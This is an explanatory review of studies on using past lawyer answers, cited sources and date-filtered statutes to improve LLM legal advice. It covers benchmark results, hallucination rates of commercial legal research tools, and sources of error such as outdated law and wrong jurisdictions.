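Later work gives several reasons not to apply the finding to past legal answers. One is that random labels are often right by chance, about half the time when there are two options. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), researchers made every label wrong instead. On a hate speech dataset, the model GPT-J was up to 80 percentage points more accurate with correct labels than with wrong ones.

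A more important reason is that the original experiments picked examples at random, whereas a legal retrieval system picks the ones most similar to the question. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) tested 15 models and found that similar examples worked best. Giving those examples random labels significantly reduced performance on almost every dataset. This makes sense, because the answer to a nearly identical question is worth copying. Wrong answers should therefore do more harm in an answer bank with a good search than in one with a poor search.

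Legal answers are also much longer than labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* tested only classification and multiple choice, but it describes a later experiment by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh that used worked solutions to problems such as math questions. Wrong equations in the solutions did little harm, but pairing a solution with the wrong question did a lot. A wrong deadline in a legal answer may be like a wrong equation, since the answer still reads as a sensible reply to its question.

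The effect of examples also depends on how capable the model is. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gave models eight worked solutions to similar math problems. For the stronger models, this was usually no better than a plain instruction to reason step by step. Replacing half the text in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to the largest model. Older models, including a small Llama 2, did improve with examples. The researchers also found much the same scoring problem as in JBE-QA. A common scoring program had looked for the answer in the wrong place, which made replies without examples seem worse than they were.

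This suggests that gains measured with Llama 2, like some of LSIM's, could be smaller with a current model. But the math results may not fully carry over to law, because a math problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, while the answer to a legal question depends on rules that aren't in the question and that the model may not know. Examples also still help some models outside law. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a test of date and time problems, Gemma 2 (9B) got 12.0% right with no examples, 36.8% with two examples of the same type and 41.4% with eight.

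### Similar cases and unrelated cases

The closest thing to a properly controlled test in law involves predicting criminal charges. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Legal Judgment Prediction*, Shui, Cao and colleagues (2023) gave five models the facts of 560 Chinese criminal cases and asked them to pick the right charge from 112. Some prompts included similar past cases with their charges. Others included the same one or two common cases for every question, so those cases were usually irrelevant.

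The irrelevant cases hardly helped and sometimes made the results worse, while similar cases helped, especially with GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Both kinds have the same format, so format can't explain the difference. Shui and colleagues conclude that similar cases help a model recall legal knowledge it already has.

A simpler explanation is that a similar case often contains the answer. The most similar case, found by word matching, had the correct charge 48% of the time. A majority vote among the 17 most similar cases was right 58% of the time without an LLM. When the researchers simulated better and better searches, ChatGPT eventually did worse than a program that just copied the charge from the case it was given.

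Copying a past answer is riskier with legal advice, because an answer contains more than one label and one different fact can make it wrong. But copying is a useful baseline. If users would do just as well reading the closest past answer unchanged, the LLM adds only the risk of new mistakes.

### Past decisions that bind the result

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested past decisions as binding precedents in non-legal tasks. People and GPT-4 Turbo decided whether moderators should remove comments from three Reddit forums, or rated how toxic two groups of users would find social media posts. In one version of each task, they were given written rules. In the other, they were given the 15 most similar past decisions and marked which ones applied. The most common decision among those marked automatically became the result.

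Compared with the written rules, this raised people's accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points in four of the five groups, and the model's by 20.8 to 32.9 points in the same four. But the number of decisions was small, and the largest gain for people, in a coronavirus forum, is based on only ten comments.

The researchers also asked people for their own decision after they had looked at the past ones. In those four groups, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions made with the written rules. Seeing relevant precedents didn't help much there, and the gain came from having to follow them. But in the fifth group, a forum where people judge each other's quarrels, free decisions improved by 20.0 points and binding ones didn't improve significantly. Chen and Zhang didn't test free decisions with the model, which would have been the closest equivalent to putting past answers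 in a prompt.

A legal service can't treat lawyers' past answers as binding. In the Reddit task, the moderators' own decisions defined the correct answer, but earlier lawyers can be wrong, so a service can't settle a legal question by counting three of their answers as votes. It could still copy the step in which someone marks which precedents apply. A model could first check each past answer against the user's facts, and only the answers that pass would go into the final prompt.

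### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out what past answers contribute to legal advice, researchers would need to give the same current model the same questions with different material in the prompt. All the prompts should include the same short instruction about length, tone and giving the most urgent advice first. Otherwise, researchers could attribute improvements to the past answers that an instruction alone could produce.

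| Version | What the model gets besides the question and the instruction |
|---|---|
| Instruction only | Nothing |
| Unrelated answers | Three lawyers' answers to unrelated questions |
| Closest answers | Three lawyers' answers to the most similar questions |
| Altered answers | The closest answers, with the deciding rule changed in each |
| Law only | The statutes and cases that govern the closest questions |
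| Law and answers | The same law plus the closest answers |
| No model | The user simply gets the closest past answer, unchanged |

If unrelated answers beat the instruction alone, examples convey something about manner that is hard to put into an instruction. The gap between unrelated and closest answers shows how much the match matters. Yao and colleagues did not make this comparison when they tested LSIM. An operator could use the gap between "law only" and "law and answers" to judge whether an answer bank is worth keeping once the model has the relevant law.

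The test with altered answers would be the most informative. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* points out that such a test is hard to build for long texts, because each altered answer must be wrong but still look normal. A lawyer could write these answers by hand. For the question about the meth pipe, the altered answer could be that a pipe never supports a possession charge, whatever a laboratory finds in it. If the model repeats this false rule to a new user, it is taking the law from the past answers, which would help users when those answers are right but mislead them when they are out of date. If it ignores the false rule, it is relying on its training, and the past answers mainly affect how it writes.

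The graders should be lawyers who practice where the user lives. They should research each question before reading any replies and shouldn't see the original forum answer. They should count serious legal errors, missed issues and false citations, and grade the writing separately. Otherwise good writing could lead graders to overlook a legal mistake, as may have happened with Claude 3 Opus's essays.

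The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. A rough formula for the number of questions needed to compare two versions is:

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

Here δ is the difference in error rates that the researchers want to detect, and d is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two replies has a serious error. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With d = 0.20 and δ = 0.08, n is about 245. Seven versions would produce 1,715 replies, which would take one grader about 286 hours at ten minutes each. A team with less money could test only the versions with unrelated, closest and altered answers, which would take about 123 hours to grade.

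The researchers should also report results separately for questions with and without a very close match in the answer bank. The charge-prediction results suggest that the legal benefit will be mostly for questions with such a match. If most questions lack one, an overall average could make past answers look useless even though they help some people a lot.

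## Retrieving the sources experts cited instead of their answers

When a lawyer's answer cites a statute or a web page, a retrieval system can look up that source instead of the answer. A source usually states the rule in general terms, so it carries fewer assumptions about another person's situation, and the user can open it and check. *Experimenting with Legal AI Solutions* (Li, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 and found that the model contradicted legal experts somewhat less often. A stronger model without retrieval did better still. Tests from 2026 suggest that retrieved law helps current models a lot when the answer is a particular deadline or amount, but much less when they have to write a full legal opinion.

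### How the test worked

Li and colleagues took questions posted on the Reddit forum r/legaladvice between January 2021 and October 2022. Law professors and law students wrote an answer to each and cited a source. In one question, the poster's father had taken the family dog during a divorce and might give it away. The expert replied that dogs are personal property in Ontario and listed what a court would consider, such as who paid for the dog. The source cited was a web page on Ontario pet custody law.

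The researchers set some questions aside for testing and built a searchable collection from the 850 sources cited in answers to the rest. For each test question, the system compared embeddings and gave GPT-3.5 the one source that matched best, without the answer that had cited it. The experts' judgment therefore influenced the response only through their choice of sources. A page that an expert found useful for one dispute over a dog will probably be useful for the next, but it may not cover what the owner should do first.

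In a second version, GPT-3.5 wrote a search query and received an article that Google found. The researchers had the experts' answers but didn't try a version that retrieved them, so the study can't show whether retrieving sources works better than retrieving answers. That test would have taken little compute, since the answers are typically shorter than 100 tokens.

Every prompt also contained the same three example questions with experts' answers, so even the prompts without retrieval included past answers, though not ones chosen for the question. The examples may have indicated how long an answer should be and which country's law to apply. No version was tested without them, so their effect is unknown.

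### The results

GPT-4 then compared each reply with the expert's answer and decided whether the two contradicted each other.

| Model | What it could look up | Replies contradicting the expert | Number out of 229 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Nothing | 4.4% | 10 | 2.4–7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | The web | 8.3% | 19 | 5.4–12.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Expert-cited sources | 8.7% | 20 | 5.7–13.1% |
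| GPT-3.5 | Nothing | 11.8% | 27 | 8.2–16.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Nothing | 13.1% | 30 | 9.3–18.1% |
| Command R+ | The web | 14.4% | 33 | 10.4–19.5% |

The counts and intervals are calculated from the published percentages. Li and colleagues report 323 test questions, but the published 4.4% contradiction rate can't come from that total, because 14 contradictions would be 4.3% and 15 would be 4.6%. The only total up to 323 that fits all six percentages is 229, which also fits the published breakdown by area of law. The researchers don't explain the difference.

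Giving GPT-3.5 the sources experts cited reduced its contradictions from 27 to 20. The drop could be due to chance, depending on how many new contradictions retrieval caused, which the researchers don't report. If retrieval removed seven and caused none, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁷ = 0.016. If it removed nine and caused two, the probability is 0.065, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Without retrieval, GPT-4-turbo's lead over GPT-3.5 is harder to attribute to chance, since p would be 0.008 even if the two models failed on entirely different questions.

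The researchers conclude that 850 sources work as well as the whole internet. The two versions differ by only one answer, but with so few questions the true gap could be up to about five percentage points in either direction. Results by area of law are even less reliable. Civil rights was one of the two hardest areas, but it has only 12 questions, so one answer changes its score by about eight points.

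One published example suggests a smaller benefit than the researchers claim. A 16-year-old's car door had swung open and hit another car, and the teenager had wiped off the paint and left. Given a web article saying that damage under $2,000 doesn't require police involvement, GPT-3.5 answered that the accident might not need reporting. Given an expert-cited source, it answered that leaving could count as a hit-and-run, which matched the expert's answer. Li and colleagues credit the source with conveying the "proper nuance". But the excerpt they print is about who pays for damage to a car, such as from a falling light pole, and doesn't mention leaving the scene. GPT-3.5 had probably picked up the rule in training. If so, the web article misled the model, and the expert-cited source helped only by not doing the same.

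### American questions with Canadian answers

Most people who post on r/legaladvice are American, but the experts answered under Canadian law because that was the law they knew. *Evaluating AI for Law* (Bhambhoria, Dahan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same dataset, describes how the law students treated questions about US law as if they had arisen in Canada. They dropped those that made no sense there, such as questions about specific gun laws.

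This can turn good advice into an error. In an example from the earlier paper, a tenant's lease was due to end in late April. The landlord wanted notice by March 1, but the lease allowed until March 31, and the tenant asked whether they could rely on the lease. The reference answer says that in Ontario a tenant must give at least 60 days' notice. Sixty days before April 30 is March 1, so this supports the landlord. A model that told the tenant to rely on the lease could have been right where the tenant lived, and the judge should still have marked it as contradicting the expert. (The source printed beside this answer is the page about pet custody, presumably by mistake.)

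The results therefore measure agreement with Canadian law rather than the quality of the advice for the people who asked. They may also slightly overstate the benefit of retrieval. A model given the sources that experts cited for Canadian answers can infer from them which country's law to apply, while a model without retrieval can infer this only from the three examples.

### Answers that say too little

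A reply passed unless it contradicted the expert, so it could leave out the most important point and still pass. In the earlier paper, GPT-4 sorted replies into five classes: consistent with the expert's answer but containing less, consistent but containing more, the same, contradictory, and not comparable. Only the contradictory class counted as disagreement. The reference answers were also limited to 200 to 300 characters, which left little for a reply to contradict.

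Under this scoring, fewer than 5% of GPT-4's replies contained errors. But when law students compared some of its answers with human ones, all six comments that Bhambhoria and colleagues published lean toward the human answer. The students mostly complained that GPT-4's answers were vague or wordy, or cited nothing.

Retrieval can look harmful when the replies written without it are vague. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked two small models about the rules of Abu Dhabi's financial center. An automatic checker scored how strongly each reply contradicted the rules, from 0 to 1. Adding the rules to the prompt worsened Qwen2.5's score from 0.081 to 0.189 and Teuken's from 0.096 to 0.256. But the researchers found that the replies written without the rules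 misstated obligations and cited nothing. Those replies contradicted the rules less because they made few specific claims. Qwen2.5 covered 17% of the relevant obligations without the rules and 30% with them.

Li and colleagues' scores could hide the same effect. If so, sources helped GPT-3.5 more than the drop from 27 to 20 suggests. GPT-4-turbo's lead could also come partly from caution, or partly from a GPT-4 judge favoring a model from its own family, as LLM judges are known to do.

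### Whether retrieval still helps stronger models

Li and colleagues did not test GPT-4-turbo with sources. They justify using retrieval with GPT-3.5 because GPT-4 could cost 60 times as much. Their test was also too easy to show much benefit for a strong model. Even if sources had removed half of GPT-4-turbo's ten contradictions and caused no new ones, the improvement would not have been statistically significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.06).

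*GPBam*, a benchmark by Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), is much harder. Models write full legal opinions on 81 practice cases for the German state exam in public law. On average, the reference solutions are about 7,000 words long and cite 52 provisions. Three LLM judges score the opinions from 0 to 100, and no human has graded them. Without retrieval, Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4, Gemini 3.7 Flash 67.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 43.8, and the other 29 models scored lower.

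The researchers used eight search methods to retrieve statutes for seven of the models. They also supplied the provisions that the reference solution cites, as an almost perfect search would.

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary search | Best of eight searches | Provisions from the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.8 | 45.1 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 32.9 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
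| Qwen3-Next (80B) | 30.6 | 28.5 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.6 (35B) | 30.6 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| gpt-oss (120B) | 29.8 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 35.6 |
| Magistral Small | 23.3 | 21.5 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22.0 | 19.5 | 22.9 | 25.2 |

An ordinary search, which combined embeddings with word matching, found only 3.5% of the provisions that the solutions cite and lowered four of the seven scores. Supplying the right provisions helped every model, but only by 4.0 points on average, so most of the difficulty evidently lies in applying the law. The fourth column overstates typical performance because it takes each model's highest score from eight attempts.

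The three models that received only the names of the right provisions, without their text, gained almost nothing (−0.2 to 0.6 points). So the benefit came from the wording of the law, not from a hint about which issues to discuss. This also suggests that LSIM's much vaguer labels would do little on their own.

Among these seven models, the stronger ones didn't gain less. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 4.1 points when given the right provisions, while the two weakest models gained 2.6 and 3.2. But Zubaer and colleagues didn't test the two leading models with retrieval, and those may need it less. When the researchers asked models for the text of provisions that the solutions often cite, Claude Opus 5 scored 74.5 on ROUGE-L against the official wording, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 50.8, and Gemma 4 18.5.

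In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026) got a very different result with questions about financial regulation, nearly all of it Mexican. The questions ask for facts such as a deadline, a monetary threshold or the responsible authority. The table covers the 98 questions for which the search found text containing the whole answer.

| Model | Correct without the text | Correct with the text |
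|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31 | 97 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28 | 97 |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 26 | 98 |
| Qwen3.6 (27B) | 24 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 | 98 |
| gpt-oss (120B) | 16 | 95 |

With the text, the models scored almost equally, so those that scored lowest without it gained the most. Without the text, Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Sonnet 4.6, perhaps because the prompt allowed models to decline to answer and Sonnet 5 did so more often. Anthropic's more capable models, which ran in a different setup, got 54 to 65 right without the text, so they still had at least a third of the answers left to get right.

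These figures overstate the improvement a user would see, because the search found the whole answer for only 98 of the 191 questions. If retrieval changed nothing on the other 93, Sonnet 5 would answer 76 more of the 191 questions correctly, a gain of 40 percentage points, and the more capable models would gain 17 to 23 points. LLMs did all the grading, and no legal expert has checked the reference answers.

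Retrieval can also spoil answers that a model would have got right. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gives a formula for the net effect:

change = (share not known × gain) − (share known × loss)

On general questions, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 18.5% correctly without retrieval (the "known" questions). Retrieval lowered its accuracy by 51.2 points on the known questions and raised it by 8.0 points on the others. The net change was 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0 points, so a weak model doesn't always benefit from retrieval.

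A strong model makes fewer mistakes for retrieval to correct and has more correct answers to lose, but it may also be better at ignoring unhelpful text. Cengiz (2026), in *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 300 multiple-choice questions from the entrance exams for legal training in Poland. The model got 278 right without retrieval and 289 with it (p = 0.072). The published counts imply that retrieval corrected 21 of its 22 mistakes but made 10 of its 278 correct answers wrong. In the formula's terms, the gain is 0.073 × 95% − 0.927 × 3.6%, or 3.7 points.

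Retrieval made a larger difference to whether the model could name the provision behind its answer. In Cengiz's test, it did so for 47.0% of the questions without retrieval and for 70.3% when the prompt contained the right provision. Users need that reference to check an answer, even a correct one. The effect can be much larger in a small model. In *GRACE* (2026), a test on Canadian statutes, 19.5% of the citations from a 4-billion-parameter model lacked support when it had the statute, compared with 83.2% when it didn't. The model had always been given the statute's text during training, which probably made the second figure worse.

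The clearest comparison of a weaker and a stronger model comes from outside law. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested both on the same 250 questions about nuclear fusion. With retrieval, Gemma 4's score rose from 34.7 to about 49, while GPT-5.4's rose only from 63.2 to about 64.

Still, a good search can matter more than the choice between two strong models. In *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 both answered with retrieved text, and their average correctness differed by only 1.6 points (82.3% and 80.7%). Changing the encoder that ran the search moved the average from 74% to 94%. *Legal-R1* (2026) adds newer support for Li and colleagues' argument about cost. It describes an 8-billion-parameter model that was trained on legal material and can search several times before it answers. The model beat GPT-5.4 Mini by 3.4 points on two sets of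 legal tasks, although the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better.

None of these tests evaluated current models on the law of individual US states, which is what most people on Justia or r/legaladvice need help with. Like the Mexican questions, many of theirs probably depend on one provision, such as Minnesota's exception for drug residue in a pipe. The text of the statute is likely to help even a strong model answer them.

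## Errors that remain when legal answers rest on retrieved text

A model that answers from retrieved law can still go wrong if the search finds the wrong text, the model misreads the right text, or the rule applies to another jurisdiction or year. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial retrieval-based research tools for US lawyers and found false or misleading statements in 17% to 33% of responses. Those tools are now old, but research systems from 2026 make the same kinds of mistakes. The error with the best-tested remedy is the use of outdated law, which can be reduced by filtering out provisions that weren't in force on the relevant date.

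### The test of commercial tools

Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 questions and registered them before testing so that they couldn't drop unfavorable ones later. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Another 70 were about a particular court's law or a recent change, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

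The researchers graded every response by hand. Another grader, working separately, agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 responses (κ = 0.77). A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer, or answered correctly without citing anything.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
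|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate only because it so often gave no usable answer. Of the three tools, it is the closest to an answer bank, since it searches only articles in which Thomson Reuters' own lawyers explain the law, so including good writing by lawyers in the prompt evidently didn't guarantee a good answer.

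GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three tools hallucinated less often overall. But when the two Thomson Reuters tools gave a direct answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than one from GPT-4.

Westlaw's error rate was 33% and Lexis+ AI's was 17%, but Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, and a longer answer has more chances to go wrong. If every word carried the same risk of error, Lexis+ AI's error rate at Westlaw's length would be 1 − 0.83^(350/219) = 26%. Length could therefore explain about half of the gap between the two error rates.

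### The vendors' replies and the age of the tools

Before the study, LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". The first version of the study left out Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) recounts that the company granted access after critics objected to the omission, and that Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

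Both companies disputed the findings, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed a lower rate, and offered to work with the researchers on benchmarks. LexisNexis said its promise was real linked citations, "not perfection". The objection that the questions were harder than everyday ones is fair, and Magesh and colleagues agree that their rates don't estimate how often lawyers meet errors in ordinary use. Thomson Reuters's internal tests are a much weaker reply because outsiders can't inspect them.

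The researchers ran their questions between March and May 2024, before LexisNexis released Protégé and Westlaw released its current CoCounsel. There seems to be no public retest of these newer products, but at least one failure has been documented. In *U.S. v. Farris* (April 2026), a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, although the cases it cited were real.

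One brief can't show how often this happens, so the best 2026 figures come from research systems. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions using Canadian rulings found by a search, and 23% to 29% of their claims lacked support in those rulings. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), the best system reached the wrong conclusion on 13% of questions about recently changed German law. These figures measure different things from the 2024 rates, so they don't show whether retrieval has become more reliable.

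### Poor searches and misread sources

Each commercial tool listed the documents it had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare them with the answer and judge what had caused a hallucination. The 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* reports how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated response, which can have more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
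|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply (wrong place, court or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly or misread the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's tool made about twice as many errors as Lexis+ AI. A poor search contributed to an error on about 8% of all questions with Lexis+ AI (0.47 × 17%) and 7% with Westlaw. Bad reasoning or misreading contributed to an error on about 5% of questions with Lexis+ AI and 20% with Westlaw. The tools differed mostly in how they used the text they found, so a better search would not have closed the gap.

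A search can fail by matching words instead of legal meaning. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a definition of the unrelated term "moral turpitude". When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge. The researchers suspect that the search matched the plaintiff's name, William Luther, and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the short ruling.

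Misreadings often involve text that a court quotes or describes without endorsing. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in things they made in the online game Second Life, but the court had only described an announcement by the company that ran the game. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the ruling that struck it down. Lawyers' replies on a forum may cause the same problem when they repeat the user's mistaken belief before correcting it.

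### Rules from another jurisdiction

One of the Canadian questions came from a user in Yukon. The system found a ruling by the Supreme Court of British Columbia, and the retrieved text named both the court and the province, but the answer attributed the ruling to Yukon's courts. This is worse than openly citing a ruling from another province, because the user has no reason to check whether it applies in Yukon. LSIM has no jurisdiction filter, so it is at least as vulnerable to this error.

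An AI tool can also draw on the wrong area of law within the right country. When asked about a deadline in the bankruptcy rules, Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in the tax court.

### Law that has changed

Even a careful study's answer key can go out of date. Ask Practical Law AI answered that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed a ban on gun purchases by people under domestic-violence restraining orders. Magesh and colleagues graded this answer as false, which was right in spring 2024 because the court had held a closely related ban on possession unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June.

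Prior and colleagues tested changed law directly, using six German statutes. They gave Gemini 3 Pro old and new versions of the same provision and had it write questions whose answers depended on the difference. Two law students and a lawyer reviewed 697 of the questions and kept 312.

The law behind 115 of the questions changed after November 1, 2024, too late for the tested models to have learned about the change in training. One question concerns a tenant who objects to an eviction notice by email on February 20, 2025. Until the end of 2024, the tenant would have needed to sign a letter by hand. Since January 1, 2025, an email has been enough, so the objection is valid.

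The other 197 questions require an older version of the law, and 84 of them need several provisions. In one, a police officer orders a blood test for a driver in March 2017 although a judge is available to decide. This was unlawful at the time, but the law changed that August to let the police order such tests themselves, so a model that applies today's law gets the wrong answer.

The date filter runs before the search. A simple text-matching program finds the date of the events in the question, t, and the system keeps only versions of the law that meet this condition:

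start date ≤ t < date of replacement

For the tenant, this removes the version that required a signature. The model also identifies which statute applies. To find the provisions, the system can then compare embeddings, take the six closest passages and retrieve the full provisions they came from. Alternatively, the model can pick provisions from the statute's table of contents. In both cases, the model answers from the full text of those provisions.

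The next table shows how often each model reached the right legal conclusion. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers, and a legal expert who graded 192 of them mostly agreed (κ = 0.75).

| Model and type of question | No retrieval | Web search | Date filter + embeddings | Date filter + table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, recent change | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, recent change | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
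| GPT-5.2, older law | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, older law | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.2, older law, several provisions | 42.9% | 39.3% | 57.1% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law, several provisions | 26.2% | 64.3% | 73.8% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, older law, several provisions | 27.4% | 29.8% | 39.3% | 45.2% |

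Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so random guessing would often get about half of them right. Without retrieval, GPT-5.1 did worse than that on questions about recent changes in the law. We would expect this if the model confidently applied the old rule, because the reviewers kept only questions where the old rule gives a different result. None of its answers earned full marks for legal reasoning.

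The date-filtered systems did much better on recent changes, with 83% to 87% of conclusions correct. But only 46% to 51% of their answers earned full marks for reasoning, so the systems often gave the right conclusion with faulty or incomplete reasoning.

Web search was unreliable, helping Opus 4.5 a lot but making GPT-5.2 slightly worse. On the questions about older law, answers produced with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher (out of 1) when the events happened after October 2014 than before. Prior and colleagues suggest that web searches tend to return current versions of a statute even when the question concerns an old one.

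The two filtered searches did about equally well on recent changes. Prior and colleagues conclude that finding text from the right period matters more than how the system searches for it. This is plausible, but they don't measure it fully. They report, without giving figures, that removing the filter substantially lowered accuracy on a subset of questions. The filtered systems also searched a clean collection of statutes, which probably accounts for part of their lead over web search.

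### Old replies in an answer bank

A version of a statute has a start date and, once it is replaced, an end date. A lawyer's reply usually has only a posting date, so the filter can't be used to check whether the reply is still correct.

Suppose a German tenant asked in 2023 whether an emailed objection was valid, and a lawyer correctly answered no. If another tenant asks the same question in 2025, the old reply is an almost perfect match, but it is now wrong because the law has changed. Nothing in its wording would reveal this. If 3% of still-correct replies went out of date each year (an invented figure), 26% of ten-year-old replies would be wrong, since 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 0.26. Replies about the same rule would also go out of date on the same day, so agreement among three old answers is little evidence that they are still correct.

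An operator could record which provisions each reply cites, and withdraw the reply for review when one of them changes, much as GerLayQA's filter did. This would be harder with Justia's short replies, because many cite no provision. For those, a program could search for the governing provision and check whether it has changed since the reply, but it might pick the wrong one.

The date of the user's events also matters. Prior and colleagues' questions all include a date because Gemini wrote them that way. Real users may write "last month" or give no date, so a public service would have to ask for it.

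### Where search fails and where writing fails

Zhao and colleagues tested searching and writing separately, using 532 questions about Canadian case law. Half of the questions imitate ordinary people and half legal professionals. Real users' questions are private, so Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote these from real rulings. Like GLEAR's questions, they may be unrealistically complete. Law students and a paralegal found the relevant rulings for each question, then edited an answer that an LLM had drafted from those rulings.

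In one question, an ex-partner keeps entering the user's house, even after the police have been involved. Two of the search systems returned a murder case that also involves an unwelcome entry, but in that case the police entered the suspect's trailer without permission.

The best of 46 search setups placed 46% of the experts' chosen rulings in its top ten results, compared with 19% for the best word-matching search. These figures understate how well the searches worked, because experts who reviewed the results for 30 questions found relevant rulings that had been scored as wrong.

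Ordinary people's wording made the search somewhat harder. On a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, the best setup scored 0.505 for laypeople's questions and 0.537 for professionals'. The gap was larger in simpler setups. The best setup drafts an answer and then searches again using the draft, which probably helps because the draft contains legal terms. An answer bank should have less trouble with everyday wording because its stored questions also come from ordinary people.

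To test the models' writing, Zhao and colleagues gave each model either rulings that experts chose or rulings that its own search found. The table shows the share of claims that lacked support in those rulings and the share that matched the expert's answer.

| Model | Unsupported, experts' rulings | Unsupported, search results | Matches expert, experts' rulings | Matches expert, search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
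| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.6% | 23.4% | 58.1% | 43.3% |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 20.2% | 25.5% | 62.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 25.1% | 29.0% | 57.9% | 42.0% |

Supplying better rulings reduced unsupported claims by only 2 to 5 percentage points, so most of these claims come from the writing step. It also raised the share of claims that matched the expert's answer by 14 to 16 points. A poor search therefore seems to change what the answer is about more than it adds unsupported claims.

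Many unsupported claims are harmless, such as a sentence that introduces the topic. Zhao and colleagues checked 25 unsupported claims from the Gemini system and judged about 40% to be real errors. Since 23.4% of all its claims were unsupported, about 9% of the total would be false or misleading, though with such a small sample the true figure could be from about 5% to 14%. The answers averaged 11,550 characters, or very roughly 1,900 words, so even 9% probably means several errors per answer. One answer stated the opposite of the ruling it cited, which held that lawyer-client privilege prevents a certain disclosure.

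The models' answers also strayed from the question. In a sample of 25 Qwen claims that didn't match the expert's answer, 80% were irrelevant or too detailed, and only 8% were hallucinations. Even when such claims are accurate, a layperson has to work out which parts of a long answer matter.

### Checks a builder can add

Date filters have the strongest direct evidence of the available checks, from Prior and colleagues' test. The evidence for place filters is indirect, because Zhao and colleagues put the user's province in each question but didn't filter the rulings by province. A strict filter would shrink this collection too much, since only four or five of its 1,117 documents (0.4%) came from Yukon. An answer bank split by state would have the same problem. Any place filter should at least keep national law in the search. The program, not the model, should print the court and province beside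 each citation, because the Yukon error shows that a model can mislabel a ruling even when its input includes the correct label.

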